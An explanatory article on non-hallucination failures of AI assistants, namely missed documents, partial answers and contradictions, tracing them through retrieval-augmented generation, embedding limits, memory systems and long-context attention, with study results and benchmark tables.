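# Missed information, contradictions and incomplete answers in AI assistants

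## What can go wrong when nothing is made up

AI assistants are programs that answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model, a system trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. Many also connect the model to documents, such as a company's contracts, a patient's record or web pages. Their best-known failure is hallucination, a statement that is false or that the model's sources do not support. Invented court cases are the usual example.

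An assistant can also fail its user without inventing anything. It can miss a document that mattered, or answer only the easy half of a question. It can also answer the same question yes one day and no the next. One of those answers must be wrong, but the wrong one may quote a real contract that has since been amended. Users often don't point out failures. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) examined ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 and found that in 78% of those that failed, for any reason, the user gave no overt sign of a problem.

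Missing information also gets less attention than hallucination, at least in medicine. In *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor*, Roberts, Bedrick and colleagues (2026) mention ongoing interviews with clinicians. All eight interviewed so far raised worries about hallucinations. None had thought seriously about missing information until the interviewer brought it up, but all eight then agreed it was a significant concern.

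### From question to answer

Suppose a company is up for sale, and a lawyer asks an AI assistant which of the company's contracts contain a change-of-control clause, which lets the other side cancel or renegotiate if the company gets a new owner. The company has thousands of contracts on file, and twelve of them contain the clause.

The simplest design would give the model every contract, but a model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. The window is measured in tokens, the pieces of text a model reads and writes, which average about three quarters of an English word. A window of 8,000 tokens holds roughly 6,000 words, perhaps one long contract. Newer models have far larger windows, but Roberts and colleagues, writing about hospital records, point out that irrelevant pages still add expense and delay, and that leaving them out is generally better anyway.

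So most systems first retrieve passages from the collection, and the model then writes its answer from them. This design is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) built a RAG system like those in commercial use and, in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, sorted its errors into 16 types by the stage that caused them. Before any question arrives, such a system cuts the documents into chunks and turns each chunk into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is close to the lists for text with similar meaning. When a question arrives, the system embeds it too and fetches the chunks with the closest embeddings. Another model reranks these chunks, and only the top-ranked ones go to the model that writes the answer.

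A relevant document can be lost at any of these points. In an example from Leung and colleagues, the question was why the Philippines is prone to typhoons. The search missed the passage with the answer because it referred only to "the country", and the name was in a different chunk. A contract that defines a "Triggering Event" on page 2 and grants the right to cancel on page 30 could cause the same problem. When a question concerned the financing of two companies, every top-ranked chunk was about one of them. A missed passage can also lead to a false answer. When a question asked which of two defendants got the longer sentence, the search found the passage with the eight-year sentence, but the reranker put it below the cut-off, and the assistant answered that the other defendant's four-year sentence was longer.

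A model may receive only a small part of the source text. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that compares a question with each sentence in a set of scientific papers. It takes the 12 closest sentences, adds key phrases from them to the question, and searches again until it has 60 sentences. This limit keeps the whole input within an 8,000-token window, but it also means the model doesn't receive any other sentences, even if the answer depends on them.

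A model can also give an incomplete answer when it has the right passages. Roberts and colleagues separate cases in which the search fails to return something important from cases in which the search returns everything and the model leaves it out. Partial answers often arise in the second way, when the model writes its answer. One of Leung's questions was how a dividend reflected a company's strong performance. The answer correctly gave the operating income and the net profit but left out what the dividend showed, which was that the company could generate enough profit and keep its cash flow healthy.

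Contradictions can arise in several ways. The search may return both a contract and the amendment that deleted its change-of-control clause, and the model may base its answer on either. A reworded question may retrieve different passages. Most systems also pick each token partly by chance, so a second run on identical passages can produce a different answer. A single sentence can also contradict itself, as when Leung's system wrote that one company had changed its board "earlier, in December 2021", while the other had done so in October 2021.

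Some assistants use an agent, a model that works in a loop, choosing its own searches and tool calls and when to stop. A later search can find what an earlier one missed, but the agent can also stop too early, because nothing in its design sets how many searches are enough. An agent that has found nine contracts and gets nothing new from two more searches may well report nine as the total, even if there are more.

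### Nine contracts out of twelve

Say that this happens. The assistant lists nine contracts, and all nine do contain the clause.

The three missing contracts are omissions, which are items that the task required and the answer lacks. The list is a partial answer because everything in it is correct but it covers only part of what the lawyer needed. If the assistant had added a contract with no such clause, that would have been an error of commission, which is something in the answer that is wrong or harmful.

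A contradiction takes two statements by the same system that cannot both be true, for instance that the lease has the clause and that it does not. Inconsistency is broader and includes any change in the answer when nothing relevant has changed. If the lawyer repeats the question and gets eight contracts instead of nine, the assistant is inconsistent, but the two lists need not contradict each other, since neither has to claim to be complete. A good average score over many runs would not make the assistant reliable on the one run whose answer the lawyer uses.

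Three standard measures describe the list of nine. Precision is the share of returned items that are correct, here 9 out of 9, or 1. Recall is the share of correct items that the system returned, here 9 out of 12, or 0.75. F1 combines them as a harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays closer to the lower number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 1 × 0.75 / 1.75 ≈ 0.86

F1 gives the two kinds of error equal weight. An assistant that listed sixteen contracts, the right twelve plus four wrong ones, would have a precision of 0.75, a recall of 1 and the same F1 of 0.86. The lawyer would much prefer that list, because opening sixteen contracts and striking out four takes an afternoon. Checking the list of nine would only confirm that those nine are right, without leading the lawyer to the other three. Roberts and colleagues point out that the usual remedy for hallucination,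 linking each claim to its source, has the same problem, because missing information has no link to click.

### Is a missing contract a hallucination?

It depends on which definition one uses. *The Case for Repeatable, Open, and Expert-Grounded Hallucination Benchmarks* (2025) notes that the field has not settled on one working definition of hallucination, and the nine listed definitions differ widely.

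*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) would not count this as a hallucination. It requires a test to first fix a reference world, meaning whatever counts as true for the task, such as a source document or a database. An output contains a hallucination if and only if at least one of its claims is false in that world, and all nine claims here are true. The paper treats planning errors separately, as cases where a system has the facts right but acts badly on them. An agent that writes up its list even though its log shows half the folders unopened would seem to have made a planning error.

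The survey *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite view. It assigns each question a set of acceptable responses and calls anything outside that set a hallucination, including responses that are partly correct. If the only acceptable response names all twelve contracts, a response that names nine is a hallucination. The survey also counts internal contradictions as hallucinations. *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which describes models trained to detect hallucinations, includes both contradiction within the output and "information omission" among its 11 types, though omission counts only where the task calls for a complete account of the material provided. *Beyond Facts* (2025) extends the term to "intent hallucination", which covers answers that leave out part of the user's request. On its factual questions, the models often first acknowledged that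 their response might not fully meet the request, and then gave a wrong answer anyway.

The narrow definition is easier to apply, but it can treat two answers with the same omission differently. "These nine contracts contain the clause" is true, but "Nine contracts contain the clause", on its natural reading, is false. By Liu's definition only the second is a hallucination, although both leave out the same three contracts and cause the lawyer the same problem. Liu and colleagues let whoever builds the test decide which claims to extract from an answer, so two careful testers could disagree about this case.

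It still makes practical sense to keep the word "hallucination" for false and unsupported statements and to count omissions separately. Martin-Boyle and colleagues argue that merging the two hides different failures with different remedies. The remedy for wrong statements is to check citations, numbers and equations, while the remedy for omissions is to ask follow-up questions or list the items that an answer must contain. *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026), a paper on mental health chatbots, also separates the two and rates each on its own ten-point scale.

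### What experts found missing

Martin-Boyle and colleagues arrived at the distinction by watching scientists read answers about their own work. In the first phase, two scientists wrote 68 questions about their own papers, put them to the 60-sentence system described above, and commented on each answer. The two scientists and a model developer labeled the problems line by line. They then worked with another scientist and a specialist in human-computer interaction to merge 49 different labels into seven categories.

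In the second phase, ten other scientists each wrote twelve questions about their own papers. They first criticized the answers freely, then went through them again with a list of 34 questions drawn from the schema. All seven categories came up again in the free comments, and the final schema has 20 error patterns.

Incomplete answers form one category and incorrect answers another, so an answer can fall into either, both or neither. Self-contradiction sits with the incorrect answers, apart from the types of hallucination. The omissions range from large to small:

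- ignoring a whole paper or a whole section
- missing the main point
- giving a definition without a crucial part
- leaving out references, or events from a timeline
- getting the general idea across without the details
- failing to connect a table or figure with the text about it

Small omissions can do as much damage as large ones. One answer correctly named the four measurements that engineers had made on a set of microphones before deployment, but left out the calibration settings, the equipment and the test conditions. The experts said the description would be misleading without these details.

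Before they saw the list of questions, eight of the ten scientists had noted a missed main point, and eight had noted missing details. Only one had noticed a fabricated citation, and eight more did after seeing the list. This is the reverse of the lawyer's situation, probably because these scientists had written the papers and knew what should be there. The frequencies should not be applied to current products, since the system ran on Mixtral, a small open model chosen to work on local hardware, but current products probably make the same kinds of omission.

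### Why a test for false statements cannot see the gap

Most tests of long answers have looked for false statements. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026) describes the dominant method, which is to break the answer into single claims, search for evidence on each, and report the share that the evidence supports. The list of nine contracts scores 100% by this method because the evidence supports all nine claims. The method doesn't check for contracts that the answer leaves out. An answer that named only one contract would also score 100%, and with less risk, because each additional claim could be wrong.

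In *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) set out to measure whether answers stay within a given document, and saw that short, evasive answers could do very well. Asked for the main reasons that revenue fell in the third quarter, a model could reply that the company had faced challenges which affected its revenue, and the document would support every word. They therefore had judge models first disqualify any response that does not sufficiently address the request. That catches empty answers, but a list of nine contracts does address the request and would very likely get through.

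A test can detect the gap only if it has an independent account of what a full answer contains. In *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025) extract the relevant facts from background texts they assume contain everything important, then compute the share of those facts that appears in the answer. They criticize an earlier shortcut that divides the number of supported facts in an answer by a preset number and caps the result at 1. With that number set at nine, the answer to the lawyer's question would have received a perfect recall score.

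The ranking of models can depend on whether researchers score missing facts or contradictions. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested answers to questions about images. Gemini 2.5 Pro included the essential facts in 67.7% of its answers, compared with 59.9% for GPT-5. But GPT-5 avoided any conflict with the known facts in 64.7% of its answers, compared with 58.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

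Chen and colleagues wrote a checklist of about 15 items for each of 1,813 everyday questions. The best of the 14 models they tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, left out 29.2% of the items and got 4.1% wrong. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest error rate, 2.6%, but it left out 38.6% of the items and ranked third when omissions were counted as well.

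## How document search misses relevant material

Suppose the lawyer's assistant made no reading mistakes but listed only nine of the twelve contracts because its search didn't give the model the other three. After the chunking, embedding and reranking described earlier, the system puts as many chunks as fit into the prompt, the text the model reads. A contract that drops out at one step rarely comes back at a later one.

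### Before anyone asks a question

A chunk is often only a few hundred tokens long. If an answer straddles the boundary between two chunks, each holds only part of it, and both may look irrelevant. Clean-up rules can also delete text. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Muthyam, 2026) measured this loss on 500 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. The system cut the paragraphs into chunks of 80 tokens and discarded leftover pieces of fewer than 20. For 23 of the 500 questions, the answer was lost in this process, so no search could have found it. With chunks of 140 tokens, the number fell to three.

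Larger chunks have drawbacks too, since fewer of them fit into the prompt and each embedding has to represent more topics at once. Many systems let neighboring chunks overlap by a sentence or two, so that an answer cut at a boundary still appears whole in one chunk. Overlap doesn't help when the two parts of an answer are many pages apart, as with the "Triggering Event".

The system then stores the embeddings in an index, which is a snapshot of the collection. A contract uploaded this morning is missing from the index until the next update. If the parties amended a contract last week, the index may still hold the old text, and the search can return a clause that no longer exists. Large collections change all the time. *Re:CAP* (Joshi, Bhathena and colleagues, 2026) describes production systems at JPMorgan Chase with 70 million and 123 million passages, and points out that any hand-made list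 of the right documents for a question also goes out of date.

### Matching the question to the text

To compare a question with a chunk, most systems multiply the two embeddings position by position and add up the products. A higher sum means a closer match. This lets a question about "change of control" find a clause about "transfer of a majority of the shares", although the phrases share almost no words. But the system computes each chunk's embedding before it receives the question, and must represent the whole chunk as one list of numbers (384 in Muthyam's system), so exact details such as a clause number or a rare name easily get blurred. *Engineering the RAG Stack* (Wampler, Nielson and Seddighi, 2026), a review of such systems, notes that embedding search can miss more relevant passages when a query needs an exact match or when the text is unlike the model's training data, especially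 in specialized fields.

Keyword search can miss relevant documents that don't use the words in the query. The standard method, BM25, scores a document by how often it contains the query's words, and gives rare words more weight. It will reliably find "Section 14.3(b)", but it will probably miss a lease that contains only the phrase "beneficial ownership passing to a third party" if the query describes the same thing in different words.

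Hybrid search runs a keyword search and an embedding search, then merges the two lists. A common method gives each document 1/(60 + rank) points from each list and adds them up. A strong result in one list can then make up for a weak one in the other. For example, a contract that ranks 3rd by keywords and 40th by embeddings gets 1/63 + 1/100 ≈ 0.0259, just ahead of a contract that ranks 20th in both lists and gets 2/80 = 0.0250.

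How much keyword search adds to embedding search depends on the embedding model. Joshi and colleagues tested about 100 questions from HotpotQA, where each question needs two Wikipedia passages out of 5.2 million. The first 500 results from a small embedding model contained 77% of the needed passages, and the first 500 hybrid results contained 86%. The first 250 results from keyword search alone contained 83%. On MuSiQue, whose questions need a chain of two to four facts, a larger embedding model from OpenAI found 85% alone, while the hybrid with the small model found 77%. Adding keyword search to a weak embedding model is an easy improvement, but a better embedding model may help more.

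### Where to cut the list

The system keeps only the k highest-ranked chunks. Recall at k is the share of all relevant items that appear among those k results. Suppose that each of the twelve contracts has its clause in a single chunk, with one exception, and that the search ranks them like this:

| Results kept (k) | Relevant contracts among them | Recall at k | Precision at k |
|---|---|---|---|
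| 5 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 7 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| 20 | 9 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 10 | 0.83 | 0.20 |
| 500 | 11 | 0.92 | 0.02 |

With a cut-off of 20 chunks, the lawyer gets the same nine contracts and misses three. The relevant clause in the tenth is split across two chunks, and the higher-ranked one is 31st. The eleventh uses different vocabulary and ranks somewhere in the 400s. Someone uploaded the twelfth after the index was last updated, so the search can't find it at any cut-off.

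A low cut-off also limits recall, however good the ranking is. With k set to 10, even a perfect search could return only ten of the twelve contracts. The limit does no harm when one passage answers the question, but it makes a complete list impossible.

Published scores can hide this. Muthyam reports a hit rate, which counts a search as successful if any of the top k chunks comes from the right source. That is a sensible measure for questions with a single source, but it would count the lawyer's search as successful at k = 5 even with eight contracts still missing.

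### Reranking and packing

A system can fetch more results and then sort them more carefully with a reranker. A good reranker processes the question and a chunk together, so it can detect signs of relevance that a comparison of two precomputed embeddings misses. It is also much slower, so systems run it only on the results that the first search returned. If the lawyer's system reranks the first 100 results, the contract in 31st place has a decent chance of moving into the top 20, but the one in the 400s has no chance because, as Joshi and colleagues stress, a reranker only reorders the results it receives.

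Not every reranker adds information. The one in Muthyam's experiments had hardly any measurable effect, probably because it sorted the chunks by the same kind of embedding similarity the search had already used.

Finally, the chunks have to fit into the prompt. Muthyam's system had room for about 452 tokens of retrieved text, because its small model, FLAN-T5, could take in only 512 tokens. When the system fetched five chunks instead of two, the share of questions for which it found the right source rose from 72.6% to 83.4%, and the share for which the text of the answer made it into the prompt rose from 69.9% to 79.6%. But the share of exactly correct answers rose only from 45.5% with two chunks to 48.1% with three, then fell to 36.7% with five.

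The sharpest drop came with chunks of 120 tokens. With five chunks instead of three, the prompt contained the answer for more questions (81.8%, up from 76.6%), but exact answers fell from 49.6% to 19.6%. Muthyam suspects that the longer prompt overloaded the model or exceeded its limit. The limit seems a likely cause, because the question came after the retrieved text and could have been lost when an overlong prompt was cut off. Current models accept much longer prompts and wouldn't fail in this way, though they can still overlook text in their prompts.

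### A limit on single embeddings

Even a perfectly trained embedding model could not serve every possible question, because with one list of numbers per document, some groups of documents can't be returned together without others. In the simplest case, each embedding is a single number. Suppose contracts A, B and C have the numbers 1, 2 and 3, and a contract's score is its number times the question's number. A question with a positive number ranks C and B highest, and one with a negative number ranks A and B highest, so no question can return A and C without B. Changing the contracts' numbers only changes which pair can't be returned without the third.

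Longer embeddings allow more combinations, but Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) showed in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* that no fixed length is enough for every collection and set of questions. Their argument uses a table with a row for each question and a column for each document, with +1 where the document is relevant and −1 where it isn't. The table's sign rank is the smallest rank (number of independent rows) of any table of numbers with the same pattern of plus and minus signs. If the sign rank is r, the embeddings need at least r − 1 numbers, and r numbers are always enough. Sign rank can be arbitrarily high, so any given length is too short for some tables.

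To estimate when this matters in practice, Weller and colleagues used an optimization program to adjust question and document vectors directly, without using any text. The program tried to make every possible pair of documents rank highest for some question, and they added documents until it failed. Extrapolating from small cases, they estimated that it would fail at roughly 500,000 documents for embeddings of 512 numbers and 250 million for embeddings of 4,096. These figures reflect what the program could achieve and are not a proved limit. In principle, embeddings of just four numbers, placed along a suitable curve, let a question pick out any pair from any number of documents, but the differences between scores become too small to use.

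They also built a dataset called LIMIT, with 50,000 short documents that each list what one person likes and 1,000 questions such as "Who likes apples?" Each question has two right documents. For the best single-embedding models of the time, the top 100 results included on average fewer than 20% of the right documents. The mathematics allows much better results, since the paper estimates that embeddings of 4,096 numbers should be ample for 50,000 documents. So the low scores reflect how developers train embedding models at least as much as they reflect the theoretical limit.

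Several methods can get around the limit. Keyword search got close to a perfect score on LIMIT because its vectors have a separate position for every word in the vocabulary. But LIMIT suits keyword search unusually well, since the questions repeat the exact words of the documents. Models that keep a separate vector for every token did much better than single-embedding models but still missed a good part of the answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 1,000 questions correctly when given a small version with 46 documents to read in full, but having a model read millions of documents for each question would be too expensive.

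Repeated search also helps. In the example with three contracts, one search can return A and B, and another can return B and C. A reranker can then discard B, leaving A and C. The limit applies to one query against one embedding per document, so a system that combines methods can avoid it. A system that relies on a single embedding search may hit the limit when a question combines several conditions, such as "leases in Ohio with a change-of-control clause and no cap on damages", because the matching documents may have little else in common.

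### Which stage causes the wrong answers?

Several research groups have taken a system's wrong answers and traced each one to a stage. Aghajani Asl, Asgari-Bidhendi and Minaei-Bidgoli (2025), in *FAIR-RAG*, built a system that lists the facts a question requires, checks the retrieved passages against the list, and searches again for whatever is missing. They sorted 200 of its errors, drawn equally from four sets of questions, with a language model proposing the categories and human experts checking them:

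- 32.5% were retrieval failures
- 31% were generation failures, in which the model had the right evidence and still answered wrongly
- 24.5% came from the check on the evidence, which misread passages or declared them sufficient too early
- 12% came from the steps that broke up the question, rewrote queries or filtered passages

The retrieval failures occurred mainly because the collection did not contain the required fact. Even a perfect search would have failed in those cases, so the 32.5% does not measure how often search misses a document that is in the collection.

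Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When to Retrieve During Reasoning*, analyzed 847 failed questions from a system that decides while reasoning whether to search. They attribute 43% of the failures to gaps in the collection, 31% to searches at the wrong moment, which disrupted the model's reasoning, and the remaining 26% to badly worded queries, for instance when "Washington" could be a person or a state. None of these categories covers cases where the model had the right passage but misread it. Such misreadings accounted for almost a third of the errors in FAIR-RAG, so they probably occurred here too, and were presumably either placed in one of the three categories or left out of the count.

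It is hard to tell whether a search failed because of the retriever or because of the query. *Doctor-RAG* (Jiao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) treats these as different errors. If a sensible query fails to bring up the evidence, the error is attributed to the retriever. If the query is misdirected, for example because it contains a made-up name, the error is attributed to the reasoning that produced it. When a run contains several errors, only the earliest counts. A small model trained to make these judgments agreed with a larger model's labels in 81% of cases overall, but in only 62% of the cases with a misdirected query. The system also had more trouble repairing errors of missing evidence. It corrected 24% of the reasoning errors, but only 17% of the retriever errors and 13% of the misdirected queries.

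The share of FAIR-RAG's errors caused by retrieval depends on the mix of questions as well as on the error categories. Retrieval caused 47% of its errors on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions about often obscure facts, which implies an average of about 28% on the other three sets.

The share of errors due to missing text can change even when the search method doesn't. Muthyam gives a rate for each stage, and these rates put an upper limit on that share. With two chunks, the answer was absent from the prompt for 30.1% of the questions, and 54.5% of the answers were not exactly right, so missing text can explain at most 55% of the errors. With five chunks, the figures were 20.4% and 63.3%, so the maximum falls to 32%. It falls partly because the system found the answer more often, and partly because the model did worse with a longer prompt, which added errors not caused by missing text. Likewise,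 if a company switches to a better model, a larger share of its errors will come from search, even if the search hasn't changed.

There is no general rate at which search causes wrong answers, and a rate measured on one system is a poor guide to another. In the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), Guo argues that diagnosing a retrieval system with several stages takes at least as many independent measures as there are stages. For a particular system, the practical approach is to take a sample of wrong answers and check whether the missing fact was in the collection, then in the index, then among the top k results, then in the prompt. The first of these places where the fact is absent is where to start.

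Most test questions in these studies have one short answer, which is either right or wrong. The shares above therefore don't measure how often search causes the incomplete answers the lawyer worries about, such as a list with only nine of twelve contracts.

### Looking for what the search missed

Measuring recall requires a complete list of the relevant documents, and a company with 100 million passages doesn't have one for each question. The Re:CAP method of Joshi and colleagues therefore looks for evidence that something is missing. It works on top of an existing system:

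1. The system answers a question as usual, and a language model lists the topics that the answer and the retrieved documents cover.
2. The model writes five new questions about relevant topics that seem to be missing. Each must contain a name, number or date taken word for word from the original question or answer, so that the new questions don't drift away from the subject.
3. The same search engine fetches up to 50 documents for each new question.
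4. A language model reads every new document and keeps only those that add a topic or a new aspect of one.
5. The process repeats until nothing new turns up, normally for at most three rounds.

Re:CAP found 90% of the needed passages on MuSiQue while looking at an average of 238 documents per question. A single hybrid search that returned 500 documents found 77%. Of the needed passages that Re:CAP found, 29% were not among the first 500 keyword results. A new question produces a new ranking, so a passage ranked 5,000th for the original question can rank in the top ten for another. On HotpotQA, Re:CAP found 89% and hybrid search found 86%, but with 98 questions that difference could be due to chance.

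Re:CAP did not always do better than ordinary search. On TREC-COVID, a collection of biomedical papers with around 493 relevant documents per question, it found 22.1% of the relevant documents after looking at 378 documents. The first 500 keyword results contained slightly more, 24.1%. In one HotpotQA setting that used embedding search alone, Re:CAP did 3.6 percentage points worse than an ordinary search with the same number of documents. On the sets with a few needed passages per question, when it missed a passage, it was nearly always because none of its new questions retrieved it. The language model that judges the documents rarely rejected a relevant one.

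On TREC-COVID, about 21% of the relevant documents the method recovered appeared in none of the three 500-document lists from keyword, embedding and hybrid search. Three annotators read 123 such documents from TREC-COVID and MuSiQue, without knowing which dataset each came from or how the model had judged it. By majority vote, they found that 79% added relevant information that the original answer lacked. This is perhaps the best evidence for the method, since it doesn't depend on the datasets' own lists of relevant documents.

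An audit takes 250 to 500 calls to a language model. On the test sets, it cost between $0.59 and $2.05 per question, so Joshi and colleagues recommend auditing periodic samples rather than every user question. The number of gaps an audit reports is also a poor warning sign, since on one set of web searches it found a gap for almost every query.

A more serious problem for the lawyer is that Re:CAP counts topics, and it treats several examples of the same thing as one topic. Once the search has found nine contracts with a change-of-control clause, the topic counts as covered, and a tenth contract may look redundant. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge this and advise anyone who needs a complete list of instances to add a finer measure. The method suits a question like "What are the risks in this acquisition?" much better than "Which contracts contain this clause?"

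### When the collection is the assistant's own memory

Some assistants keep notes on earlier conversations and search them when the user comes back. This is a form of document search, and it can lose information in much the same ways. *MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026) divides the process into three steps: summarizing a conversation, storing the summary among existing notes, and later retrieving the notes that seem relevant. Each step has its own typical failure. A summary may reduce "deathly allergic to peanuts" to "allergic to peanuts". The storage step may treat "Dan likes burgers" as contradicting "Dan likes pizza" and fail to keep both. The search may miss a relevant note that was stored.

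Garg and colleagues built tests to provoke these failures in four memory systems. In one test, a smaller version of the lawyer's problem, a user mentions in separate conversations that they wear a fedora for a classic look, a beanie on cold days and a bucket hat in the sun. The user then asks which hats to pack for a week of mixed weather, and a complete answer has to draw on all three preferences. Most of the systems had stored the preferences but did not retrieve all of them. Retrieving more notes helped, as a higher k would for the contracts.

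It helped much less when the summary had already dropped something. In another test, a character named Thorne starts building clockwork figures only when his motivation is at least 8 out of 10. One system's notes recorded the hobby and Thorne's motivation chart, but not the threshold. The threshold was therefore lost before the search began, like the answers that disappeared in Muthyam's chunking. When asked whether Thorne would start building at 5 out of 10, the model answered "probably not" and added that he might still tinker a little, but the correct answer was simply no.

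Garg and colleagues also tested storing every conversation in full instead of summarizing it, which eliminated the summary failures. But this approach was weakest on tests that required several scattered facts, like the one with the hats, because nothing linked the separate conversations. Using a stronger language model inside the memory system helped little and sometimes made results worse, partly because it could write longer notes that cluttered the prompt. The memory system's design mattered more. StructMem, which stores notes as a network of linked facts, did well on chains of cause and effect and very badly on the hat test, while Mem0, which stores short separate facts, showed the opposite pattern. Mem0 also failed to record many details from longer texts. The conversations were artificial and deliberately difficult, so the results show where such systems fail, but not how often they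 fail in everyday use.

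## How a model overlooks text it has been given

Even if the search works and all twelve contracts with a change-of-control clause reach the model, it may list only nine of them. Some current models can take in a million tokens at once, roughly 750,000 words, but *HELM Long Context* (Mai and Attia, 2025) points out that a model that accepts long inputs does not necessarily use them well.

### How similar passages compete

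A language model connects the parts of a text through a mechanism called attention. For each new token, the model scores the earlier tokens by how relevant they are, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and combines information from the earlier tokens in those proportions. It does this many times, in parallel and in successive layers, with different scores each time. When the model is about to write the landlord's name from a lease, much of the weight should fall on the line that contains the name.

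Because the weights add up to 1, more weight on one passage leaves less for the rest. If the passage with the answer has the score s* and the others have the scores s₁, s₂ and so on, its weight is

a* = e^(s*) / (e^(s*) + e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + …)

For simplicity, treat each passage as a single token. Suppose the right one scores 10 and 1,000 unrelated tokens each score 0. Since e^10 is about 22,000, the right passage gets 22,000/23,000 of the weight, or 96%. A near-copy that also scores 10 cuts this to 49%, and five near-copies cut it to 17%. It would take about 22,000 more unrelated tokens to reduce the weight as much as the first near-copy does.

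Liu (2026) tested this account in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, using five small open models. Each text contained a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ended with a question about that code. Liu surrounded the statement with either neutral filler (random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence) or statements of the same form about nouns from a list of 51. Some of these gave the river a different code. With neutral filler, Qwen2.5-1.5B, one of the five models, answered at least 96% of the questions correctly, even at 32,000 tokens. With similar statements in the same positions, it answered 11% to 21% correctly at lengths from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens.

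Liu also measured how much attention the right statement received, and how far the probability of the correct answer fell compared with when the statement stood alone. Across 126,473 trials, attention on the statement explained 35% to 58% of the variance in this drop, depending on the model. The length of the text explained only 2% to 8%.

The experiment is better evidence about conflicting sources, such as a lease and its amendment in the same prompt, than about a model that misses one contract among many similar ones. Nearly all the damage came from statements that gave the river a different code, and nothing in the text marked 4821 as the right one, so even a perfect reader would have had to guess. Statements about other nouns did little harm in texts of up to about 2,000 tokens. Liu could not measure their separate effect in texts of 4,096 tokens or more, because all of those contained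 at least one rival code. Where there was no rival code, the losses were small, and attention explained only 2% to 10% of their variance. Liu's advice to remove duplicates and resolve conflicts before the text reaches the model, and to worry less about its length, suits conflicting sources well.

The findings may not carry over to the leading commercial models either, because the five models tested had at most 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the task was artificial. Liu also observed attention without changing it, so the study can't show that lost attention caused the wrong answers. Added length can also reduce accuracy for reasons unrelated to similar passages. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B got 59.1% right with no filler and 57.5% with neutral filler at 4,096 tokens, but only 36.0% when the filler was blank space.

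### From "lost in the middle" to context rot

The best-known early evidence that models overlook parts of their input is a 2023 paper, *Lost in the Middle*. It reported that models such as GPT-3.5 found facts most reliably when they were at the start or end of a long input and much less reliably when they were in between, so a graph of accuracy against position was U-shaped.

At least one later model no longer shows the effect on simple questions. In *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit*, McKinnon (2025) added 20 invented snippets of dialogue to the scripts of the television series *Friends*. In one, Monica tells Phoebe her favorite ice cream flavor is honey lavender. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered all 26 questions about the snippets correctly at every length tested, up to 92% of its million-token limit. But each invented fact was unique, and McKinnon included no competing or conflicting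 facts.

*Context Rot* (2025), by the retrieval software company Chroma, tested 18 models on a harder version of the task, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models became less reliable as the input grew, a decline now known as context rot. The answer's position in the input made no noticeable difference.

Chroma found that similar passages did make models less accurate. In one experiment, it asked models for the best writing advice from a college classmate, which was to write every week. It then added distractors, such as the best advice from a college professor (write every day) and the worst advice from the classmate. One distractor lowered accuracy and four lowered it further, and the effect grew with the length of the input. Claude models often replied that they could find no answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one. The question still had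 a right answer after these distractors were added, unlike with Liu's rival codes, so the experiment is better evidence that similar passages can make a model miss the correct one. It doesn't show that attention is the reason, because Chroma did not examine the models' internal workings.

Chroma attributes the decline mainly to length, whereas Liu found that neutral filler hardly reduced performance. The choice of filler may explain the difference. Chroma used essays and research papers and wrote its answer sentences to match common topics in them, so a longer input probably also contained more text that resembled the answer. But the evidence for this is mixed. When the filler was essays, models did worse if the answer matched their topic than if it was on an unrelated one, but when the filler was research papers, the topic hardly mattered.

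Chroma also tested models on 306 questions about a user's earlier chats, which is closer to everyday use. The models answered each question twice, once from a full history of about 113,000 tokens and once from an extract of about 300 tokens with only the relevant parts. All the models did much better with the extract. One question asked how many days had passed between a gardening workshop and planting tomato saplings. Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the chat history did not give the dates, although it did, and a user who had forgotten them would probably have believed this answer.

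### Eight near-identical requests

OpenAI and Meta now publish results on MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution), a test built around similar passages. According to LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR*, the model reads a long artificial conversation in which the user repeats a request, and then has to retrieve one particular instance. In the eight-needle version, the user might ask for a poem about rivers eight times, with many other requests in between, and then want the third poem back. The other seven poems play the same role as the near-copies of the attention formula, except that the model can tell the poems apart by counting.

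Scores on this test rose quickly during 2026. The spring figures come from a blog post by CodingFleet, a software vendor. The later ones come from OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, and Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3*. Meta doesn't state the number of needles, but its figures for GPT-5.6 Sol are identical to OpenAI's, so Meta very likely used the same test.

| Model | 256,000 to 512,000 tokens | 512,000 to 1 million tokens |
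|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | not given | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | not given | 36.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | not given | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% | 73.8% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 66.3% | 55.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% | 96.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 98.5% | 98.1% |

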